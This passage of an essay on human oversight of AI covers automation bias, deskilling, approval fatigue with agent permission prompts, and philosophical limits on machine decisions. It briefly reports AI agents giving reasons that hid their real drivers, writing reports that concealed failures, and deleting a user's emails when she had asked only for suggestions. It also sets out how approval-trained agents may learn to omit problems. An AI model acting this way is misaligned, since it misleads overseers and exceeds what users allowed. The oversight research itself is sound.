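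One of his examples is a company deciding how dangerous a model has to look before it gets a full safety evaluation. An AI could do the research and propose a threshold under clear written guidance, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. Another example is dividing a limited testing budget, where an AI could make routine choices and people would approve only very large shifts.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court also limited agencies' power to interpret their own authority when it stopped deferring to their readings of the laws that created them. An equivalent rule would let an AI agent choose how to do the work but not settle doubts about what it has permission to do. That rule would have protected Emily, whose agent deleted emails after she had asked only for suggestions.

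Where judges can't tell whether an agency reached the right answer, they can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its reasons. This kind of check may be less useful for AI. A human agency needs weeks to produce a careful record, so the record is some evidence of care, whereas an AI can produce 300 pages of reasons in minutes. Caputo replies that researchers may learn to examine an AI's reasoning more directly than anyone can examine an official's. That would be an advantage, but Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which AI agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and it is more useful for limiting what an AI may decide than for checking its decisions.

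### The work that automation leaves to people

Human control also depends on whether people can do what the rules require. Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial plants gives the classic argument that automation makes this harder.

A designer who sees the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part of the work. She must now also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

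Watching a machine is difficult because so little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a source of rare events for more than about half an hour. The operator also often can't know whether the machine is right. If the plant installed a computer because it decides faster and uses more information than she can, she can't independently check its decisions in the time available.

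An operator finds it difficult to take over from automation because she is out of practice. Manual skills decline with disuse, and so does the knowledge of the plant that people gain only by controlling it and seeing the results. She also starts without knowing what the plant has been doing, and it is by then in an unusual state, because the automation would have handled a normal one. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. The best automatic systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because operators intervene in them least often.

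A study of airline pilots partly supports the concern that automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control handling were mostly intact, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. These are the skills a supervisor needs most. The study also suggests that pilots retain them better if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies, so some of the decline may come from inattentive supervision rather than from automation itself.

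### Accepting wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias measure how well people supervise a machine in the short term. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Some also had a computer aid that announced when they needed to respond. The researchers told these students the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

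When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, the students using it followed the instruction in about 65% of cases. They could have avoided all of these mistakes by reading the gauges.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

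| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect disagreement unrelated to the AI. The study also included only five very experienced radiologists.

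In everyday use an AI's mistakes would usually be much rarer than 12 in 50, which reduces the total harm but may make each mistake harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in 100 did. A clerk checking software that is nearly always right is in the same position as the volunteers who rarely had a tool to find.

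### Colonoscopy after AI

Bainbridge's claim about lost skill is harder to test, because the test requires taking the machine away again. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They studied doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres who had begun to use software that highlights possible growths on the screen. After the software arrived, the doctors did some examinations with it and others without.

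The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex. But the study did not assign the two periods at random, and the centres also got busier. They went from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors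 may instead have come to rely on the software to direct their eyes and looked less carefully without it, a habit they could perhaps reverse more quickly than a real loss of skill.

The study is good evidence that hospitals should measure doctors' unaided performance after introducing AI, but weak evidence about how large or lasting any decline will be. A decline matters for oversight because a doctor who finds fewer growths alone is also less able to notice what the software has missed.

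### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents can ask for permission hundreds of times a day, which makes oversight something like Bainbridge's vigilance task. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests, but that rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous.

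The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The block rate of Anthropic's automated check did not change with session length.

The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. People blocked 143, but only six of those had passed the check. If every command had needed to pass both, 943 would have been stopped, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the check alone. If people's catches had been independent of the machine's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed. People added very little protection because they mostly caught the same obvious dangers as the check.

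Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests, either entirely or for certain kinds of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They were evidently willing to use their judgement, but not on every command. A plan comes once, concerns something the user cares about, and is short enough to read.

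Anthropic found a similar pattern in its earlier study of its customers' agents. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters rather than approving every action, and cites as evidence that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. This is a sound aim for users, but they still have to notice when to step in, and the testers' results show how easily people miss that moment.

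### Rules that legitimise bad systems

A rule that demands human oversight may do harm if people often can't do what oversight requires. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm, and some require human input to be meaningful.

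Green concludes that people mostly cannot perform the functions these policies give them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart. From this, he concludes that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because an official can answer every objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

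Suppose a welfare office wants to buy software that flags fraud, and critics say it wrongly accuses too many people. The office replies that a caseworker will review every flag, and the purchase goes ahead. If the caseworker catches one wrongful accusation in five, the other four still get through, and the office can blame a named employee for each. Without the caseworker, the office would have had to answer the critics by showing that the software was accurate.

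Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency says they will do. The public would then review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

The experiments on automation bias support Green's first conclusion fairly well. The second is plausible but harder to establish, because it requires evidence that governments would have rejected particular systems if no oversight rule had been available. Without the rule, they might instead have adopted the same systems and given people no one to appeal to. Green's remedy avoids this problem better than repeal, because it keeps the reviewer and requires proof that the review works. Its main drawback is delay. A full public review makes sense for fraud detection, but few people would want one for software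 that sorts the post.

His criticism also applies to Article 22 when organisations treat a clerk's signature as enough to avoid it. Article 14 is less open to this criticism because it requires oversight to be effective and mentions automation bias by name, but it does not specify how a developer should show that a reviewer will resist the bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the article also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested a similar safeguard in *Automation Bias and Errors* and found that two-person crews missed as many problems and followed as much bad advice as people working alone.

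### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues take Bainbridge's argument further. They claim that for AI agents "oversight degrades the overseer", because using and supervising agents weakens the attention, critical judgement and expertise that supervision requires.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the user of an agent as having several jobs at once: pursuing her own goal, approving actions, checking results and foreseeing the consequences of each step. The agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than she can read them, so she starts to take shortcuts. They cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

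Reviewers' shortcuts can then affect the machine, because many developers use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. Suppose tired reviewers approve 95% of reports that sound confident and 80% of reports that admit a problem. An agent trained to win approval will learn to sound confident and leave out problems, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, because approval is easier to record than careful scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed a complete case.

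Their slogan combines fatigue and loss of skill, which are separate effects in the evidence. The testers who approved more dangerous commands after 50 requests were probably tired or bored, and may have been as alert as ever the next morning. The Polish doctors' lower detection rate, if AI caused it, lasted from one day to the next and would take practice, not just rest, to reverse. Much of the evidence also concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people whose job was to supervise it. There is good evidence that automation can weaken an overseer. Studies that separate supervision from ordinary use are needed to test whether the act of overseeing does so, and the pilots who kept their skills by staying engaged are some evidence against it.

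One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn how they behave. This is a good reason not to wait for people to adapt, though it doesn't show that they never will.

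One argument against relying on better explanations and logs to solve the problem is that tired people don't read them and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. But the two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether explanations help, so the question is less settled than this argument makes it seem.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on human preferences can't produce it if the people giving the preferences have stopped looking closely. This reply is strong against training that relies only on approval, but weaker against methods that check an agent's work in other ways, such as running the code or comparing the agent's report with a log of what it did.

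### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures for developers and employers, a few of them new proposals, and call for research to test them. The evidence for the measures that resemble older methods is uneven.

Some measures make people think before they see the machine's answer. A clerk might have to record her own view of a loan first, or name the assumption behind her approval. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such measures with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that competes for satisfied users has a reason to leave them out.

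Other measures require human attention less often. The employer sets in advance what an agent may do alone, automated checks handle whatever needs no judgement, and the agent groups related actions for a single review. The behaviour of Claude Code's users supports this approach, since they rejected plans 13 times as often as single actions, although plans also give people more to disagree with. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The users had chosen their own settings and an AI graded the harm, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

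In the experiment with two-person crews, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the machine had not reported. Experience of failure may also help. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had met a particular kind of failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it, though this measured their opinion and not their success. Practice is the obvious remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. At a bank, the random sample of applications that clerks decide without seeing the software's answer would also give them practice, and would show whether their judgement was declining.

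Oversight also depends on the reviewer's incentives. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want employers to reward careful review and not to assign it to anyone who benefits from approval. A clerk with a target of 400 applications a day has an incentive to rush.

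The most useful measure may be to plant known errors in the machine's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Planted errors also make real ones seem less rare, which should help reviewers stay attentive. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may use the results against staff, and that people may learn to pass the test without improving their work.

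Planted errors would tell a bank whether its clerk is a safeguard at all. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that she corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. After her review, the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a bank's software is wrong 4% of the time, and the clerk who reviews its decisions wrongly reverses 1% of the correct ones. If she catches 60% of the software's errors, the error rate falls to about 2.6%. If she catches only 20%, it rises to about 4.2%, and the bank would make fewer mistakes without her. She has to catch more than 24% to reduce errors. If she can't do so even with breaks, practice and a lighter workload, the bank could still keep her so that applicants have someone to appeal to, but it could not cite her review as a reason to trust the software.

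## Decisions that some writers would keep for people

Some writers would keep certain decisions for people even if machines never made mistakes. They need a reason that doesn't depend on how able the machine is. Most arguments for human oversight rest on the mistakes machines make, so they weaken as machines improve.

### Weizenbaum and the informed outsider

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that computers could make psychiatric and legal judgements and might even get some right. But he argued that people should not give computers this work, because a computer's intelligence must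 always be alien to human concerns and it would reach even a correct decision "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum compared computers with people trying to judge the affairs of a culture they don't belong to. Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. For example, a doctor from abroad may treat the sick of a remote village better than anyone who lives there, and a program that can never catch an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. Moor also thought that people could assess a computer judge by examining the reasons it gave. He found it at least conceivable that a computer would one day support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

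Moor's reply addresses the charge that computers are incompetent, but Weizenbaum had already allowed that they might decide correctly. Weizenbaum also made a claim about who may decide, and people accept such claims in other cases. A judge must step aside if her brother is on trial, and a town would not let a visiting political scientist choose its mayor, even if either would decide well. Moor agreed that there may be good reasons to deny an outsider the power to decide. Weizenbaum needs a reason of this kind that applies to every computer, and later writers have tried to supply one.

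### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor examined three general rules for keeping decisions from computers and found a counterexample to each. One rule was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. It has some appeal, because life would be worse if a computer chose which shoe a person puts on first each morning, even if it chose competently. Moor's counterexample was a computer that made certain medical decisions so much better than people that it saved many lives. There would be a powerful moral case for letting it decide, even if people would rather make those decisions themselves.

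The example works best when the person who wants to decide is not the person affected. A doctor's enjoyment of diagnosis matters little compared with her patients' lives. But a patient may want to choose for herself between a longer life and a more comfortable one, and a computer's better predictions don't determine which she should prefer. Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, gives smaller examples, such as choosing a gift for a friend or solving the daily crossword. Having a machine fill in the crossword defeats the purpose, even if the answers are right. Having a neighbour fill it in would do the same, so these are reasons for doing something oneself, not reasons against machines in particular.

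Moor would let a computer take over decisions that people make better if the work is boring or dangerous enough. How much worse the computer's decisions can acceptably be depends on who suffers from its mistakes. Suppose human inspectors miss 20 of every 1,000 faults in a mine's machinery and a robot misses 30, but an inspector dies in the tunnels every few years. The owner should send the robot if a missed fault only stops production for a day. But if missed faults kill miners, the robot's extra mistakes may kill more people than using it saves.

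Moor thought the most reasonable of the three rules was that computers should never make decisions people can't override. He argued against it by imagining a time when computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than people do, and the accident rate rises sharply whenever people override them. It would then be better to make overriding them practically impossible.

This argument removes the driver's override but not the public's, since a government could still take the cars off the road. Kuflik similarly distinguishes overriding a computer case by case from overriding it through periodic reviews. John Ladd, another philosopher, took the stricter view that people must keep the ability to take back control wherever a computer error could be disastrous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Moor's example defeats Ladd's rule only where people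 who intervene cause more disasters than they prevent, which may turn out to be true of cars but not of chemical plants.

### Basic goals and values

Moor objected to all three rules because following them could defeat people's own goals. He preferred to ask, in each situation, whether a computer or a person would better promote human values. Because this method needs values to judge by, he set one fixed limit, that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are or which matter most.

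Moor's examples of basic goals were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. A change to these goals cannot be checked against anything more fundamental. If a computer began to promote the welfare of computers at human expense, people could not correct it by appealing to its new goals. Moor thought that reserving such changes for people would exclude computers from few decisions, because people rarely change their basic goals.

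Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who has worked on computer ethics since its early years, thinks the limit is impossible to keep. Johnson (2025) argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that values are intertwined with computer decision making. For example, a bank whose lending software counts a bad loan as ten times as costly as a wrongful refusal has already weighed its own money against its applicants' needs. Susienka (2026) observes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that such a bank would rather turn away some safe borrowers than accept a risky one, so it isn't aiming for accuracy.

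Moor could answer that people chose this ranking and the computer only applies it. This answer is weaker when the software learns the ranking from examples. Suppose a city trains software on 10,000 past decisions about which families should get public housing. The software learns how heavily officials weighed a child's illness against years on the waiting list, although no official stated or approved that weight. It hasn't changed any basic goals, but it has set a priority between two of them, which Moor's limit also forbids.

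Stating the value openly may not be enough either. Susienka cites Google's Gemini image generator, which in 2024 followed hidden instructions to show a diverse range of people. When users asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, it drew a racially diverse group. Google's developers had chosen the value but not foreseen this use of it. The psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), describes the general problem. An employer who tells an assistant to solve a problem doesn't add that the assistant must not murder anyone or spend all the company's money. Greene asks how anyone can delegate such an open-ended task to a machine "without delegating everything".

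Johnson's objection is a good reason to give up hope that machines can make decisions without involving values. It does not rule out a weaker version of Moor's limit, in which people keep the power to inspect and change the priorities a machine applies. The city could test how much weight its software gives to a child's illness, publish the result, and let elected councillors change that weight.

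Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions, which set rules as a sport's governing body does, from derivative decisions, which apply rules as a referee does. She would keep original decisions for people, a limit close to Moor's. But she classes judges' rulings as derivative, so her rule would permit the computer judge that Weizenbaum wanted to forbid.

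Scholars disagree about whether judges only apply rules. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. A jury that acquits a guilty defendant because it finds the law unjust is both applying the law and judging it. Alrawashdeh accepts that the line between the two is often blurry, which makes the distinction more useful for dividing up a task than for classifying a whole profession.

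### Transferring authority without abdicating it

Kuflik asks how much people can hand over to a computer without giving up a responsibility they ought to keep. He separates six senses of the word "responsible", which the bank's lending can illustrate:

| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal | The software's score led to the refusal |
| Functional role | The software's function is to score applicants |
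| Moral accountability | The head of lending can give reasons for the refusal and answer for it |
| Honorific | Colleagues call her a responsible person because she is careful |
| Role | Her post carries a duty to lend prudently |
| Oversight | She checks that the software still works as intended, and withdraws it if not |

A computer can be responsible in the causal and functional senses. Kuflik concludes that people may reasonably defer to a computer that knows more than they do, as patients defer to doctors, but may not give up oversight. They must be ready to review, at least from time to time, whether the computer is doing what they authorised it to do, and revoke its authority if it is not. By this standard, a bank that lets software decide every small loan has transferred authority, but it has abdicated if it has no way to find out whether the decisions are any good.

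The comparison with doctors is also the weakest part of the account. A patient who doubts her doctor can ask another, because many doctors have trained separately and would notice a colleague's mistake. If every hospital uses the same diagnostic system and few doctors still diagnose unaided, independent second opinions are hard to get. Kuflik saw part of this danger, warning that people who rely on computers until they lose touch with the experience on which the programs depend will magnify their own fallibility instead of correcting it. His condition therefore requires both a scheduled review and people who still know enough to carry it out.

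### Consciousness and moral understanding

Moor and Kuflik leave nearly all decisions open to machines that are good enough. Writers who would reserve more decisions for people often argue that machines lack something that moral decisions require. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two such arguments about weapons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will never have it. They think moral judgement takes something like moral imagination, or the ability to see a fact as a moral consideration.

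Their other argument would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing. They imagine a racist who joins an army because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys every law of war, yet something seems wrong with sending him to fight, because he kills for the wrong reasons. They argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons either, since it doesn't act for reasons at all.

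In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but have no experiences. She argues that something that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to hurt someone, and so can't be a moral agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, H. S. Thompson argued that a computer should not judge people in court unless it could recognise that it shares in their humanity, because otherwise it would lack compassion.

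The argument about rules fits programs that follow principles written out by their developers. It is less convincing for current AI models, which learn from examples and can respond sensibly to moral problems that nobody listed in advance. Sensible responses don't prove that the models understand those problems, but the lack of a complete list of rules no longer shows that they can't handle them.

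The argument about reasons holds up better, but it covers fewer decisions than it first appears to. People rarely care why a competent professional does her job. A surgeon who operates well purely for money still gives her patients what they came for. The example of the racist soldier also may not apply to machines. People may object to him because they expect him to break the rules when nobody is watching, or because his hatred insults his victims. A machine without hatred doesn't share those faults, and testers can examine whether it obeys the rules when unwatched.

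A decision-maker's motives matter more when they are part of what someone is asking for. A prisoner who applies for mercy wants an official to be moved by her situation, not only to predict correctly that she won't reoffend. So the argument from motives is strongest for pardons, apologies and forgiveness, and weak for mortgage decisions.

Véliz's objection also doesn't reserve any decision for people forever. Alrawashdeh, who agrees with her that moral knowledge requires feeling, leaves open the possibility of a computer that is conscious and feels pleasure and pain. If someone built one and people could tell that it was conscious, Véliz's objection would no longer apply. However, researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and a system trained on human writing would describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any.

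### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. When a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict and control it, so no one will be responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, the officer who sent it could not have predicted this attack, and punishing the aircraft would make no sense. Because a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths it causes, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

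Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. An officer who uses a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will do has risked other people's lives, and he can be held responsible for taking that risk. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict which visitor it will attack, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Johnson argued in a 2015 paper that whether anyone is held responsible for a machine's acts depends on the arrangements people choose, and that the technology doesn't make a gap inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ladd and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, would both presume that someone is responsible, however hard it is to find out who. Nissenbaum would drop this presumption only if careful inquiry found that nobody was at fault.

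Nissenbaum also explained why the gap can seem real when it isn't. Large groups write software, so each member can blame another. Companies treat bugs as natural events and keep the rights of ownership without accepting liability. A computer is easy to blame because it was the last thing to act before the harm. For software with a great effect on society, she proposed strict liability, under which the producer pays for harm whether or not anyone proves fault.

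These replies succeed when someone took a reckless risk or used the machine to avoid blame, but they are less convincing when everyone took care. Alrawashdeh gives the example of a nurse who follows a hospital's guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue. The woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, whoever wrote them is to blame. But even the best guidelines will fail some patients, and in those cases perhaps nobody is to blame.

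People were therefore harmed through nobody's fault before computers existed, though machines might make this more common. Suppose careful human triage leads to ten such heart attacks a year in a region, and software would lead to five. The victims would have no one to blame in either case. Alrawashdeh thinks that victims lose something important when they can't tell a wrongdoer "you have wronged me", and she may be right. Even so, it would be odd to accept five more heart attacks a year so that some victims might have someone to blame.

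The responsibility gap is a better reason to set a condition on delegation than to reserve a list of decisions for people. Before a machine takes over, the organisation should name a person who will answer for it. That person needs real control. Without it, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone whose main function is to absorb the blame, as Karen Yeung puts it in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that Susienka quotes. The clerk with 72 seconds for each loan would be in that position. Orders can put a person there too. K. Cass argued in 1996, in an analysis of expert systems described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a policy of always following the system's advice reduces the responsibility of the expert who uses it, because she no longer acts voluntarily.

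### A person who bears the weight

Susienka's own argument applies even when the machine is right and someone has agreed to answer for it. She starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall (1977) called recognition respect, which people deserve simply as moral agents. She holds that when a judge imposes a life sentence, or an insurer refuses to cover life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves to have the decision made and communicated by a human being who understands what it means for their life. She calls this bearing the moral weight, which an official does not do by only reporting a computer's conclusion.

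In her view, this duty is especially strong where a relationship already exists, as between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. Sending every defendant to the same AI court would treat them all alike, but none would have a judge who saw them as an equal in a vulnerable position.

She adds that an AI's conclusion describes people who resemble the defendant in certain ways, such as living in the same area, and that the defendant deserves a judgement about her own case. This is the weakest part of her argument. A doctor who says an operation succeeds nine times in ten is also describing other people, and a patient would be foolish to ignore that figure. An AI that reads the whole file may also take in more of a defendant's circumstances than a judge who has five minutes for it.

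Human judges don't always provide recognition, either. A judge with 60 bail hearings in a day may barely look up. A right to a human decision guarantees a person who can bear the moral weight of the decision, but not that she will. Insisting on a human decision can also keep more people in jail. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm could reduce jailing by up to 42% without more missed court dates. If that held in practice, a court that now jails 1,000 people could jail as few as 580. The other 420 would probably prefer being released by an algorithm to being jailed after a personal hearing.

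Susienka concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she doesn't want to stop people from choosing an AI judge, for example because they have suffered from biased courts. She defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, most likely those about liberty, health and relationships, and would leave the exact boundaries to public debate. If the person affected can waive this right, it is more like a defendant's right to a jury than a ban on machine decisions.

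Susienka's second argument is harder to reconcile with waivers, because it concerns the people who hand decisions over. Judges who sentence people themselves have to keep asking whether the punishments are just. Citizens who take part in public decisions keep a sense of what the philosopher John Dewey called effective responsibility for their society. If every defendant chose the AI judge, human judges would fall out of practice, even though each choice might be sensible. Susienka supports this more with philosophical argument than with data. The studies of doctors and pilots make it plausible that people lose abilities they stop using, but they measured technical skills, and conscience may not work the same way.

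A court could keep much of what Susienka wants by separating prediction from judgement. Software would estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. A judge would hear the defendant, decide whether that risk justifies jail, and explain why. This arrangement may reduce accuracy, because people working with an AI more accurate than themselves did worse, on average, than the AI alone. The court could measure the loss by comparing the judge's decisions with the software's, and the public could then debate whether the hearing is worth that loss.

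### Autonomous weapons

Weapons are the hardest test of these arguments because the decision is whether to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor data instead of human input.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a machine may fire once it obeys the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill from fear, anger or revenge, whereas a robot has no need to protect itself and can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. Arkin cited a survey of American troops in Iraq in which about 10% admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

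Arkin also designed what he called an ethical governor, a program that checks each proposed attack against written constraints. It allows an attack only if at least one constraint, derived from the mission's orders, requires it and no constraint forbids it. If the orders are to destroy tanks and a tank is parked beside a hospital, the governor blocks the shot because a constraint forbids striking hospitals.

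His criterion usefully compares machines with real soldiers rather than ideal ones, but a better record for each attack doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose human crews wrongly hit civilians in five of every 100 attacks and machines in three. If an army launches twice as many attacks because it no longer risks its own soldiers, the number of wrongful hits rises from five to six. Testers can count how often a machine mistakes a farmer for a fighter, but they lack a clear standard for another part of the law. It forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage gained, and experts disagree about what is excessive. In Moor's terms, a score could not establish a machine's competence to make those decisions, so the machine would have to justify them.

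In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow replied to Arkin that even a machine that followed the rules more reliably than soldiers might fail to respect the people it killed. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argued that fighting people while respecting their humanity requires at least a minimal relationship between attacker and target, and that machines would break it. His argument is the military counterpart of Susienka's, although she treats weapons as a separate problem.

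But modern war had weakened this relationship long before robots. A gunner who shells a position 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people there. Sparrow can reply that the gunner at least decided to fire at them, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon also decides to attack, and may know about as much as the gunner. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, which kill without anyone making the decision at the time, but they did so largely because mines can't tell a soldier from a child. That objection would not apply to a machine that could.

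The practical case for strict limits is currently stronger than the case based on respect. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the International Committee of the Red Cross's point that autonomous weapons, unlike bullets, can be unpredictable. Enemies will also try to deceive the weapons in ways that no tester anticipated, and a shared flaw could affect thousands of them at once. These reasons are weaker for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, where the targets are easy to identify and a person may be too slow. Improvements in the weapons would weaken these reasons further but would not weaken Sparrow's argument.

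### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the treaty's review conference that year ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked moves towards binding rules. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", so that states could take part without agreeing that the result would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states had endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations by September 2026.

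Campaigners hoped that the next review conference, in November 2026, would allow one year to negotiate a treaty banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations. On 21 November, the conference instead agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

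About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The convention requires the consensus of all 128 parties, so a majority of nearly 80% was not enough. According to the same article, some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines took that route in the 1990s, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything agreed in Geneva, but it would probably not bind the countries that build most of these weapons.

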